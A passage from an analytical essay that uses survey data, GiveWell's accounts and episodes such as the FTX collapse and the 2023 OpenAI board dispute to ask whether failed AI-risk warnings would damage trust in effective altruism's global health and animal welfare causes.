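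In the earlier formula for how distrust spreads, *a* was the share of a cause's supporters who think of the AI warnings when they judge that cause. For the general public, that share can hardly be above 2 percent. Even if everyone in that 2 percent lost 21 percentage points of trust in malaria nets, the largest loss in the earlier table, the public's average trust would fall by only about 0.4 points.

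But awareness of the movement was highest among people aged 25 to 45, rose with income and education, and was two to three times as high among men as among women. Graduates of a few elite universities were more likely to know of it than other graduates. Donors, officials, journalists and possible recruits come disproportionately from these groups, so *a* is probably much higher among the people whose trust matters most to the other causes.

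Of those who had heard of effective altruism, between 65 and 70 percent felt positive about it and 20 to 28 percent felt negative, though these percentages rest on roughly a hundred people at most. Rethink Priorities did not report how many of them associated the movement with AI. It gave everyone else a short description that mentioned global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks "such as artificial intelligence". Of this group, 57 percent responded positively, 36 percent were neutral and 7 percent responded negatively. So in early 2025, a passing mention of AI did not put many people off. However, the description contained no forecasts of extinction, and there was no version without AI for comparison.

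### Whose warnings are they?

If the warnings come to look foolish, effective altruists will share the blame with much better-known people. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside Geoffrey Hinton. At a summit in Britain that November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The most widely reported warnings of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and from Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the 2025 survey, 62 percent of Americans had heard of OpenAI. Many of them would therefore probably think of an AI company before a charity evaluator.

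Critics also choose different targets. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to people who ignore drones falling on shoppers because they are preparing for superintelligent dogs with thumbs. Greenwood blames a Bay Area social scene in which the researchers and AI company employees live in the same houses and read the same websites. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticizes the *AI 2027* scenario and one of its authors, Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

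Alexander also defended effective altruism against Dylan Matthews's criticisms in 2015. A reader who knows both that defense and his forecasts might well think less of the movement if they have a low opinion of the forecasts. Someone who has only seen Hinton on television has no such reason to connect AI warnings with effective altruism. The third claim in the chain, that people extend their loss of trust to effective altruism, is therefore plausible for readers who follow these arguments closely and doubtful for most others.

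### FTX and trust in the movement

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time effective altruism's most famous donor. In March 2022 the University of Oxford (2022) listed him first among notable people who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He had pledged the vast majority of a fortune then estimated at about $20 billion. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. The FTX Foundation, which many had expected to become one of the movement's largest funders, stopped giving.

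Some commentators immediately blamed effective altruism as a whole. The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quotes Michael Hiltzik of the LA Times, who thought the collapse said "nothing good" about the movement "in principle and practice". He was criticizing the movement's whole way of thinking rather than one donor's crimes.

The collapse of FTX seems to have turned hardly anyone in the general public against effective altruism. Rethink Priorities polled Americans before and after the collapse, and *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports no dramatic change in awareness of the movement between May 2022 and October 2023. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a round-up of surveys from June 2023, found that about 99 percent of people who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and that their attitudes may even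 have improved slightly. Of 233 university students who had come across the movement, 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. However, the interviewers had asked what effective altruism means and where the students first heard of it, and one reader pointed out that these questions would miss anyone who already knew the movement and now thought less of it.

People who knew of both effective altruism and FTX viewed the movement less favorably. In *Pulse 2024*, an earlier wave of the 2025 survey, nine respondents mentioned FTX when they explained effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the respondents who disliked it. In 2025, people who knew of FTX still rated effective altruism about a point lower than those who did not (4.4 against 5.6 among the best informed). This gap is what one would expect if FTX had done lasting damage among a small, attentive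 group, though people who follow financial scandals may be harder to please in general. That group may be shrinking, because the share of Americans who had heard of FTX fell by three percentage points between the two waves, to 16 percent.

The movement's own members reacted most strongly. In Rethink Priorities' *FTX community response survey results*, most said they still trusted effective altruist organisations, but over 30 percent had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Of 951 members who rated their satisfaction with the community before and after FTX's collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score for after the collapse and 4 percent gave a higher one. They gave the "before" scores from memory, which the scandal may have affected. Scores that members gave at the time show a smaller fall. *EA Survey 2022* reports an average of 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 and 6.95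 among members who answered after the collapse.

Recruitment suffered as well. Giving What We Can counted these new 10 percent pledges by starting year:

| Year | New pledges |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 533 |
| 2020 | 1,043 |
| 2021 | 1,231 |
| 2022 | 1,520 |
| 2023 | 584 |
| 2024 | 790 |

The number fell by 62 percent in the year after the collapse, to roughly its 2019 level. The movement's email newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. In the December 2022 survey, 38 percent of members said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with effective altruism, so reputational damage probably caused part of the decline.

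It is hard to say how much FTX's collapse contributed to the slower growth in pledges. FTX's money had helped the movement grow quickly, and losing it left less to spend on outreach. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had also brought a burst of publicity in 2022 that was not repeated the next year. Giving What We Can attributes its slower growth partly to slower growth in the wider movement and partly to its own strategy, since it began to focus on pledges only in early 2024. New pledges grew by another 24 percent in 2025, according to its *2025 Impact evaluation*.

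The same evaluation puts the average new member's lifetime donations at roughly $100,000. As a rough upper estimate, if FTX caused the whole drop between 2022 and 2023, the 936 missing pledges would have been worth about $94 million over several decades, spread across all of the movement's causes. But many people who never sign a pledge give to charity anyway. After adjusting for this and other factors, the organisation credits itself with only about $15,000 of each pledge, which would reduce the loss to about $14 million.

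### What happened to money for global health

GiveWell is the best place to look for harm to another cause, because it publishes detailed accounts. The total it raised fell by 41 percent in the year after FTX collapsed, but a single donor accounted for nearly all of the drop. The table combines GiveWell's total for 2021 with figures from its reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. GiveWell's reporting years run from February to the following January, and Open Philanthropy is the former name of Coefficient Giving.

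| GiveWell's year | Total raised | From Open Philanthropy | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $595 million | $300 million | $295 million |
| 2022 | $603 million | $350 million | $253 million |
| 2023 | $355 million | $100 million | $255 million |
| 2024 | $415 million | $108 million | $307 million |
| 2025 | $616 million | $100 million | $516 million |

Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell $250 million less in 2023 than in 2022, slightly more than the total drop in GiveWell's income. GiveWell describes Open Philanthropy's smaller contribution as a return to the 2020 level. Other donors gave about the same amount as before.

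Other details are less comforting. Donations from everyone else had already dropped by about $42 million in 2022, and GiveWell's 2022 year includes the giving season just after the collapse. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares also did badly that year, so many donors had less to give for reasons unrelated to trust. *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023* compares the $255 million with a forecast that GiveWell published in April 2023. GiveWell's median estimate was $330 million, and it put the chance of raising less than $260 million at about 10 percent. It already knew about FTX by then, so the scandal can explain the shortfall only if it did more harm than GiveWell expected or took longer to do it.

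The third and most suggestive detail is that donations from new donors halved in 2023, from $41 million to $20 million, while returning donors gave 13 percent more. New donors know less about GiveWell's own record than returning donors do, so they depend more on the reputation of whoever recommended it. If distrust had spread from FTX to malaria nets, we would expect roughly this pattern. But less publicity and less new wealth would also have reduced the number of new donors, and we can't separate these explanations using the accounts.

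EA Funds, which collects donations for several causes including global health and animal welfare, did worse. Its monthly donor count had been higher than a year earlier in every month since 2017, but it was about 10 percent lower at the start of 2023 and about 20 percent lower by September. Donors to EA Funds give under effective altruism's name, whereas many of GiveWell's donors may barely know of its connection to the movement. This suggests that the damage was greatest where the name was most visible, and a failed AI warning might follow the same pattern.

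The June 2023 *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports a similar impression among fundraisers for the movement's organisations. Their best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising to build the movement had suffered mildly to moderately, apart from the loss of FTX's own money. They had only anecdotes to go on, but GiveWell's later accounts mostly support their guess. By 2025, GiveWell's donors other than Coefficient Giving were giving twice as much as in 2022. The real growth was probably larger, because GiveWell had stopped counting some gifts that went straight to charities.

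GiveWell's accounts cannot show how charities for hens or shrimp fared, and those may have been more exposed.

If most of GiveWell's donors stayed after the FTX fraud, more should stay after an honest forecast that fails. But Bankman-Fried was one man, and donors could easily decide that he had fooled the effective altruists along with everyone else. The AI warnings come from the movement's own reasoning over many years, and its leading members still defend them. A donor who thought the warnings had failed would therefore have more reason than after FTX to doubt the movement's judgement, though less reason to doubt its honesty.

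### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the movement's fear of AI for nearly wrecking a valuable company. This case is more like a failed AI risk warning than FTX was, because critics faulted the movement's judgement about AI.

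The quarrel had no visible effect on support for global health. In GiveWell's next full year, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave 20 percent more, and new 10 percent pledges rose by 35 percent in 2024. Both were recovering from a poor year, so they might have risen further without the quarrel. The quarrel didn't make the movement famous either. About 3 percent of Americans met the looser test of awareness in October 2023, a month before the dismissal, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the 2025 survey.

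*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that members' average satisfaction fell slightly, from 6.99 out of 10 in a survey just after FTX's collapse to 6.77 in the weeks after the boardroom crisis. Bankman-Fried's trial and several other controversies also took place in the year between the two surveys, so the boardroom fight can't explain all of the fall. Because the directors had not publicly predicted a catastrophe, the episode is direct evidence about whether a clumsy intervention in an AI company hurts other causes, but only indirect evidence about whether a false alarm would.

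### Political attacks

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 did extend to the movement's other work, at least in words. The White House memo, for example, included a jibe about shrimp. Malaria nets would have been harder to mock because they keep children alive.

It is much harder to find a case where such an attack cost another cause money. The largest political setback for global health came in early 2025, when the United States government froze payments and ended projects across its foreign aid programmes. The cuts affected many organisations with no link to effective altruism and came well before the wave of AI warnings in 2026. GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million to fill some of the gaps. Some of its record income that year may have come from donors who wanted to help replace the lost aid, so that income doesn't prove that hostility towards the movement was harmless. GiveWell's 2025 accounts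 also end in January 2026, too early to show any effect of the attacks in autumn 2026.

Between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, the share of newcomers who liked the description of effective altruism fell slightly in almost every group, and it fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. By early 2025, 50 percent of Republicans responded positively, compared with 67 percent of Democrats. Rethink Priorities considers the overall change small. Because its description covered poverty, farm animals and AI together, it is unclear which of these causes people had come to like less.

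### Why Good Ventures left some causes

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, decided to stop funding several smaller causes. These made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants and less than 10 percent of any one area. In its official statement, Good Ventures said that working on so many things had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in and had time for. The statement does not mention reputation.

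Moskovitz went further in the EA Forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's announcement. Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of Open Philanthropy, guessed that the couple wanted to avoid grants that could hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in a way that might harm them more generally. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, but that he thought such grants "impose costs on the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". His example was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have moral standing. He thought it encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

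He soon took back his agreement because readers had misunderstood it. He had meant to agree that the grants had drawbacks of many kinds, and he called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" for the decision. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". Under his own name, Moskovitz described his anxiety about "potential retribution" for the couple's national political work. He also doubted that money for insects did more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs, and he did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

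Reputation was one of his reasons, and he did think that one grant could harm work on another subject. But in his example, the work at risk was on AI safety, and the grant was for something even stranger. He did not suggest that AI warnings were hurting work on malaria nets or hens. Good Ventures kept funding AI safety, although one participant in the discussion observed that nearly all the recent bad press had been about AI risk, FTX and billionaires' philanthropy rather than the causes Good Ventures was leaving.

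Moskovitz's experience does show how readily outsiders can hold a funder responsible for things he had little to do with. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz, and a public clarification helped only a little. After FTX, he wrote, outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's [Bankman-Fried's] worldview". He was also convinced that the movement had become less attractive to other funders as it took on more causes.

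This is the clearest case of a major funder acting on something like the worry about failed AI warnings. It suggests that the harm could happen without any change in public opinion, because a large donor who expects one cause to embarrass another can drop the first before the public has noticed either. But the decision is poor evidence that such embarrassment is common or harmful, because Moskovitz had several other reasons and did not estimate how much each one mattered.

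The losses fell on causes with few other supporters. According to one commenter, these included the welfare of wild animals and of all invertebrates, including farmed shrimp. The total budget for farm animals stayed the same, and another participant expected the money to move to other work for them. In October 2025 Good Ventures partly relented and became willing to consider grants for research on digital minds, AI policy work on the political right and a couple of smaller areas, but Open Philanthropy listed no animal causes among these in its update.

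## Can global health and animal welfare keep their reputations separate?

Good Ventures protected itself from embarrassing grants by dropping some causes. Advocates for global health and animal welfare can also try to protect their causes, by giving people reasons to support them that do not depend on trusting effective altruists about AI. This might be possible because both causes are older than effective altruism, the evidence for them does not come from AI forecasts, and organisations that share a name or an office can split up.

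### Fields that existed before the movement

Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, drew the movement and its causes as overlapping circles and asked how much they should overlap. One commenter thought only about 1 percent of the global health circle belonged inside effective altruism. The commenter crudely estimated that the movement spent $400 million on global health in 2021, about 0.6 percent of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health.

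The larger figure came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that tracks this spending, and has since gone up. Galvin (2025) reports IHME's total for 2021 as $80.3 billion, and IHME's *Health financing* gives $84 billion. Each new IHME report restates earlier years for inflation, as one of its researchers explained in CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*, and this may account for part of the difference. The $400 million is harder to check. GiveWell alone raised $595 million in its 2021 year, but it does not always spend money in the year it receives it. Even $595 million would have been less than 1 percent of the total.

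The movement's share has grown since then because governments have cut aid. Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) quotes IHME's estimate that health assistance fell to $39.1 billion in 2025, less than half its peak. GiveWell's $616 million that year was about 1.6 percent of that total. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) projects that direct health aid from its main donor countries will fall further, to its lowest level in almost two decades.

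If GiveWell lost all its donors, international health aid would shrink by less than 2 percent, so health aid as a whole doesn't depend on effective altruism's good reputation. Losing those donors would be much worse for a charity that gets most of its money through GiveWell, and for the people it serves. Another reader of Barnes's post added that the $70 billion left out more than $100 billion of other development aid, more than $500 billion that migrants send home, and over a trillion dollars that poorer countries spend on their own development and welfare.

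The commenter who made the original comparison worried instead that people in global health might leave effective altruism if AI came to dominate it, because they have so many other places to go. The independence that protects work such as distributing malaria nets from the movement's mistakes also makes it easy for the people who do it to leave. Some people the commenter had met at the movement's conferences were no longer sure they belonged. One global health worker applied to a conference in Boston only after the organisers estimated that about 10 percent of attendees would focus on global health, and would have hesitated to go if the figure had been half that.

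### Field trials and forecasts

A field trial that found in 2005 that malaria nets saved lives will still be evidence for nets in 2028, whatever happens with AI. Scott Alexander generalises this point in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, which describes the movement's beliefs as a tower. The foundation is the duty to help others when it takes only a modest sacrifice, which philosophers illustrate with a passer-by who sees a child drowning. The next levels are giving a fixed part of your income, giving it to people in the poorest countries, and caring about animals. Speculative causes such as AI are at the top. Someone who rejects those causes can still accept the levels below and keep giving. Alexander writes that a person who says "I think AI risk is stupid, so I'm against effective altruism" may be right on both counts, but that the second doesn't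 follow from the first.

Alexander is right about the logic, and the nets would still work if the AI warnings failed. But a trial that shows nets prevent deaths can't show that they are a better use of $5,000 than vaccines or clean water. Donors who follow the movement's advice usually rely on somebody's judgement about that comparison, and failed AI warnings could reasonably lower their opinion of that judgement.

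The writer Freddie deBoer calls effective altruism "a shell game" because, he argues, everybody already supports its admirable parts, such as curing malaria, while its distinctive parts, such as fear of AI, are foolish. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* that hardly anyone gives a tenth of their income, and that few of those who do think hard about where it should go. They disagree about whether the movement deserves credit for malaria nets, but neither objects to the nets themselves, so even a hostile critic of the AI work can reject it without opposing the nets.

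In the same reply, however, Alexander weakens his tower argument by admitting that people who try to calculate how to do the most good find that, under many assumptions, the answer is to prevent human extinction. He thinks anyone who has never been tempted by that conclusion has not tried the analysis seriously. If the method used to recommend bed nets also tends to lead to work on AI, failed AI warnings might be a reason to re-examine the method's other recommendations.

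How much reason a failed AI warning gives to doubt effective altruism's other causes depends on where the error came in. Suppose someone estimates that spending $1 million on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If the true reduction is one in 10 billion, each life costs $1.25 million. These invented figures illustrate Matthews's 2015 objection. No experiment can distinguish the two probabilities, so an error by a factor of 100 can easily go unnoticed. The calculation for malaria nets is similar, but researchers can count deaths in villages with and without nets, so an error that large would be hard to miss.

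Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, already evaluates the two kinds of cause differently. Its staff can use measured lead levels in people's blood to guide grants against lead poisoning, but for bioterrorism they find formal calculations less helpful and rely more on qualitative comparisons (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A failed AI warning would therefore count more against the qualitative approach than against the use of measurements. But most donors probably don't know about this difference, which they would need to know to judge the causes separately.

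### How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy split

In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm to look for giving opportunities that its own strict standards would exclude. This became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate organisation on 1 June 2017. Open Philanthropy's head, Karnofsky (2017), gave several reasons for the split in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. GiveWell recommended well-tested charities to donors of any size, while Open Philanthropy advised a few very rich donors and was comfortable with debatable judgement calls. Hardly any of the staff who worked on recommendations still did so for both groups.

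One of Karnofsky's reasons for the split was to keep Open Philanthropy's more debatable work from undermining GiveWell's reputation as thorough and "relatively non-controversial". He wanted people to be able to support or promote either organisation without the other. He did not mention AI when giving this reason, although Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority the year before. Some people who knew GiveWell had also misunderstood what kinds of project Open Philanthropy would fund. GiveWell similarly said that the split would preserve its mission and clarify its brand.

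GiveWell's split from Open Philanthropy, more than five years before FTX collapsed, was an attempt to prevent reputational spillover. It may have helped, since GiveWell's returning donors gave more after the collapse, but nobody can know what would have happened without the split.

The separation was also incomplete. Open Philanthropy paid $2.65 million for its share of the assets and took 15 employees, but the two organisations kept sharing an office, and about nine other GiveWell employees continued to do some work for both. The two now have separate finances, staff and governing bodies, according to a GiveWell statement last updated in December 2025 (GiveWell, 2017). Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, still sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures also pay up to 20 percent of GiveWell's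 running costs. A hostile journalist could quickly find these ties, even though a donor would hardly notice them.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that it now works with many donors, whereas outsiders thought of Open Philanthropy as the staff of Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and "Open" no longer fitted a group that had stopped publishing notes on nearly every conversation. It did not cite a wish to distance itself from its AI work. When asked on the EA Forum whether its relationship with effective altruism would change, Coefficient Giving answered "Nope".

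If anything, the new name ties the causes more closely together. The announcement lists lives saved from disease, improvements for farm animals and an early start on AI safety as achievements of one organisation. But Coefficient Giving also turned its programmes into funds, each with its own page and list of donors. Someone who gives to the lead poisoning fund can point to that page and truthfully say that none of the money went to AI.

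### The charge that malaria nets are a shield

The causes share more than boards and money. Alexander himself points out that the movement's organisations support one another, staff move between them and they all meet at the same conferences. Critics go further and argue that the movement uses malaria nets to make its AI work respectable.

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading effective altruism's websites and forums without taking part. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) draws on 4,836 of the documents she collected. She argues that from the beginning the movement talked to the public about global poverty, which won it credibility and recruits, while its most committed members talked about AI and human extinction and gradually led some of the recruits towards those subjects.

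Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who opposes the AI warnings, builds on this work in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. She accuses the founders of planning from the start to mislead donors, and quotes many members. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that extinction risk "cannot be the public face of EA", because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. Alexander agreed that year that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". A former organiser of local groups said in 2020 that his career coach at 80,000 Hours seemed to have a hidden agenda of pushing him towards AI.

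These quotations show that some prominent members wanted to benefit from the good reputation of malaria nets, and that some recruits felt misled. They don't show that the work on poverty was a pretence. *Historical EA funding data* counts $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, and about 63 percent of it, some $1.6 billion, went to global health, which is far more than a pretence would have required. 80,000 Hours had also openly ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and a 2019 guide for members advised them to mention several causes to newcomers so that nobody would feel tricked. A student who came for advice on poverty had more reason to complain than someone who gave money for nets, because that money did buy nets.

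Even if the charge is mostly wrong, it could change what people infer from a failed AI warning. Someone who has read Weiss-Blatt may see the warning as deception rather than an honest mistake. The charge also makes it risky to separate the causes quietly. If leaders stopped mentioning AI on their public pages but kept directing money and recruits towards it, critics would have new evidence for the charge. A separation would be safer if it changed who controls the money and staff, and if the people involved explained it openly.

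### Which causes are most exposed?

Damage to effective altruism's reputation can hurt a cause if the cause's supporters have to take the movement's word for its claims, or if it needs the movement's money. A cause may be exposed in only one of these ways.

Work on lead poisoning, for example, could lose most of its funding even if nobody doubted the science. The evidence is about as solid as it is for malaria. After a 2019 study found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the food safety authority took action, and a later study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent. But philanthropists worldwide were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem before Coefficient Giving brought together twelve partners, who committed more than $125 million. Some of the partners may care little about effective altruism, which would give the work some protection.

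Farm animal welfare is also older than the movement, but it relies on the movement's donors much more than global health does. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* very roughly estimates that the movement spent $185 million on global health and $55 million on farm animals in 2019. Total health aid was then about $50 billion a year, so the movement provided around 0.4 percent of it. Even if everyone else had spent $500 million on farm animal welfare, the movement's share would have been about 10 percent.

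Farm animal charities have some protection because much of their success has come from persuading companies to promise better conditions. A supermarket that has rebuilt its supply chain to sell cage-free eggs is unlikely to go back to caged eggs because a forecast about AI was wrong. Future promises are less secure, since a company that doesn't want to make one could try to discredit the campaigners by associating them with the failed AI warnings.

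Work on wild animals and invertebrates has the least protection if the movement's reputation suffers. Few people outside the movement work on the suffering of wild animals, and many doubt that anyone can reduce it. *Analysis of EA funding within animal welfare from 2019-2021* found that wild animal welfare rose from 0.9 percent of the movement's animal funding in 2019 to 28 percent in 2021. One reader warned against taking this as a trend, because the latest grant covered two years. A cause that depends on a few grants can lose its share after a few refusals, as Good Ventures' later withdrawal showed.

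| Cause | What supporters take on trust | How much it needs the movement's money | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | That nets beat other good charities | Little for health aid as a whole, more for particular charities | Low |
| Lead poisoning | Much the same | A lot | Low for trust, higher for money |
| Farm animals | That their suffering matters enough to act on | Much more than global health | Moderate |
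| Engineered pandemics | Judgements about a disaster that has not happened | Some, though governments also pay | High for trust, lower for money |
| Wild animals and invertebrates | That they suffer, and that people can help | Probably most of it | High |

The last column is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it assumes that donors inside the movement could lose faith. After FTX collapsed, members reacted far more strongly than the public did. A cause that depends on members therefore can't count on their staying calm, even though they have already accepted unusual arguments and might be expected to be more loyal than outsiders.

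Small causes are also more vulnerable to a drop in the movement's giving. If giving to every cause fell by a fifth, health aid would lose about 0.3 percent of its money, based on the movement's share of that aid in 2025, while a cause that got nine-tenths of its funds from the movement would lose 18 percent. *Historical EA funding data* estimates that animal charities received only about 5 percent of the movement's funding in 2022, so most of the money lost in a general decline would come out of global health, but the smaller loss to animal charities would hurt them more.

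### A separate movement for AI safety

Barnes suggested that effective altruism and AI safety should each expand into new fields rather than into each other. AI safety would recruit from people who work in AI. Effective altruism would keep a relationship with AI safety like the one it has with global health, where its members contribute to a much larger field that doesn't belong to them.

Some readers thought both sides would gain. One had met someone at a 2023 conference in London who learned that the movement's conferences covered AI safety only after completing an AI safety fellowship. Clearer labels might have brought that person in sooner. Another reader thought effective altruism's core ideas were too new and too little known to survive being absorbed into AI safety, even if AI was the most pressing problem.

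Some separation has already happened. According to MacAskill, AI safety student groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on campuses by October 2025. A student who joins an AI safety club today may never hear about effective altruism's work on malaria nets, and would have no particular reason to blame GiveWell if the AI warnings later looked foolish. In the earlier formula for spreading distrust, separation lowers *a*, the share of a cause's supporters who think of AI when they judge that cause.

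It can't lower *a* to zero, because past ties remain on record. MacAskill quotes a list by Caleb Parikh of people in AI safety who are "at the very least EA-adjacent". The list includes Evan Hubinger, Buck Shlegeris and Yudkowsky, who have given some of the best-known warnings, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell. A reporter could easily connect a failed warning with effective altruism, even if the two movements never held another conference together.

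A complete separation would also cost the other causes money. Alexander describes friends who believe the AI warnings, spent ten hours on a spreadsheet comparing an AI charity with a malaria charity, gave up and donated to both. People who first encountered AI safety as a separate field would have less reason to make that comparison. The sums may soon be large. MacAskill expects hundreds of people to have substantial amounts to donate as AI companies rise in value, with new donations totaling billions of dollars. Whether any of that money goes to animal welfare or global health may depend on whether the donors ever come across those causes.

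### A new name for the AI work

When 80,000 Hours announced its turn towards AGI, a commenter who was sad to lose the old advice service made a smaller proposal. They wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work as a sister organisation with a distinct name, and to keep the old name for a broad service, even a lean one, for people interested in any cause.

Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one. But they had to decide what to do with their existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey the urgency they felt. They wanted to "honestly communicate" what they thought was the world's top problem. They accepted that a narrower focus might lose some of their traditional audience and could even reduce their impact on AI.

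The honesty argument is an obstacle to this plan. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years. If a broad site had kept that ranking, a failed warning would still have hurt its reputation, and dropping the ranking would have hidden the staff's opinion. The plan would have worked best if people who honestly disagreed about AI, or had no view on it, had run the broad site.

Other causes can get much the same protection by building their own institutions. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours recommended two other sources of career advice, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. Someone who finds work on a hen campaign through Animal Advocacy Careers doesn't depend on anyone's AI forecast. GiveWell is the most successful example of this approach. The approach doesn't require the agreement of people who warn about AI, and it doesn't involve concealing anything. But building a name that donors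 trust takes years, which makes it difficult for the newest causes.

### Making AI part of the movement's identity

MacAskill proposes nearly the opposite. Under his plan, perhaps half of the movement's public debate online would be about the transition to a world with AGI. At least 30 percent of its teaching material would cover neglected areas, such as the danger of a few people using AI to seize power. Work on global health and farm animals would continue.

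He is impatient with worries about effective altruism's brand. He writes that after FTX, the movement's core adopted a "PR mentality" that achieved little and made the movement duller. He thinks a bit more controversy will do effective altruists little harm, because they say unpopular things and have already angered the left, the right and the technology industry.

That is probably true of people who have already made up their minds, but it is less convincing for everyone else. Only 1 or 2 percent of Americans could explain what effective altruism is in 2025, so most future donors and recruits have yet to form an opinion of it. Under MacAskill's plan, the first thing many of them hear about it would concern AI. This would raise *a* for any cause that uses the movement's name. It would matter much less to a cause with its own name, so his plan and an independent GiveWell could coexist.

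MacAskill sees a reasonable chance that AI better than humans will not arrive within ten years. He wants a movement that could cope with that, and treats his own focus as a plan for five years. If the movement openly repeated that its timing could be wrong, a late arrival would look more like an outcome it had prepared for. This would help less if people came to regard a warning of catastrophe as false.

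### Credit if the warnings prove right

MacAskill has the impression that effective altruism's communications staff want to play down its focus on AI. He thinks this wastes an advantage, because effective altruists were early to "the most important trend of our generation" and could take credit for that. Keeping reputations separate would stop the other causes from sharing that credit, since a donor who doesn't connect GiveWell with the AI warnings won't think better of GiveWell because of them.

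Suppose the supporter from the earlier example, who takes the movement's word about malaria nets, is 80 percent sure that effective altruists reason well and assumes that bad reasoners' warnings never come true. The table compares the two effects by showing how much this supporter's trust in advice about nets would change after each result.

| Stated probability of the event | Chance the supporter gives it | Trust gained if it happens | Trust lost if it does not |
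|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 8 points | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 72% | 8 points | 21 points |

With the 90 percent warning, the loss is much larger than the gain, but the supporter also thinks it less likely. The expected gain is 0.72 × 8 and the expected loss is 0.28 × 21, both about 5.8 points, allowing for rounding. The two always balance if people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, because someone who expects to trust a charity less next year should already trust it less.

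On these assumptions, a cause's supporters would expect separation to leave average trust in it unchanged. Separation helps only if the warnings are more likely to fail than supporters think. If the true chance of the event were 90 percent, a cause that stayed close to the AI warnings would gain about 5 points of trust on average. If it were 20 percent, the cause would lose about 15. Leaders who believe the warnings should therefore be less eager to separate than leaders who privately doubt them.

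In practice, the benefits of separate reputations probably outweigh the drawbacks. The study of publicity about American brands found that bad news spread to competitors and good news did not. A correct warning of extinction would also earn no credit, because nobody would survive to give it. A charity that has hired staff and promised bed nets to a district may be hurt more by losing a tenth of its income than helped by gaining a tenth.

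Effective altruism's reputation on AI probably matters little to work on malaria nets, but it could help or hurt work on wild animals and shrimp much more. If effective altruists become known for anticipating AI when others laughed, donors may consider their next strange idea more fairly, and shrimp advocates would have reason to keep the movement's name.

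## Should AI warnings be toned down to protect the other causes?

Advocates for shrimp or malaria nets can choose the name they work under, but they can only ask other people to be quieter about AI risk. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks many of the people warning about it are already too quiet.

On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace uses the fable of the boy who cried wolf to argue that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as an alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth raising to stop one attack. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She knows of nobody who did, but she thinks it is a mistake to rush to say so, because doing so concedes that even one unfulfilled warning would have been shameful. She suspects some people who see real dangers stay silent because they think the movement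 will get only one chance to raise the alarm.

### From ninety-nine false alarms to twenty-two

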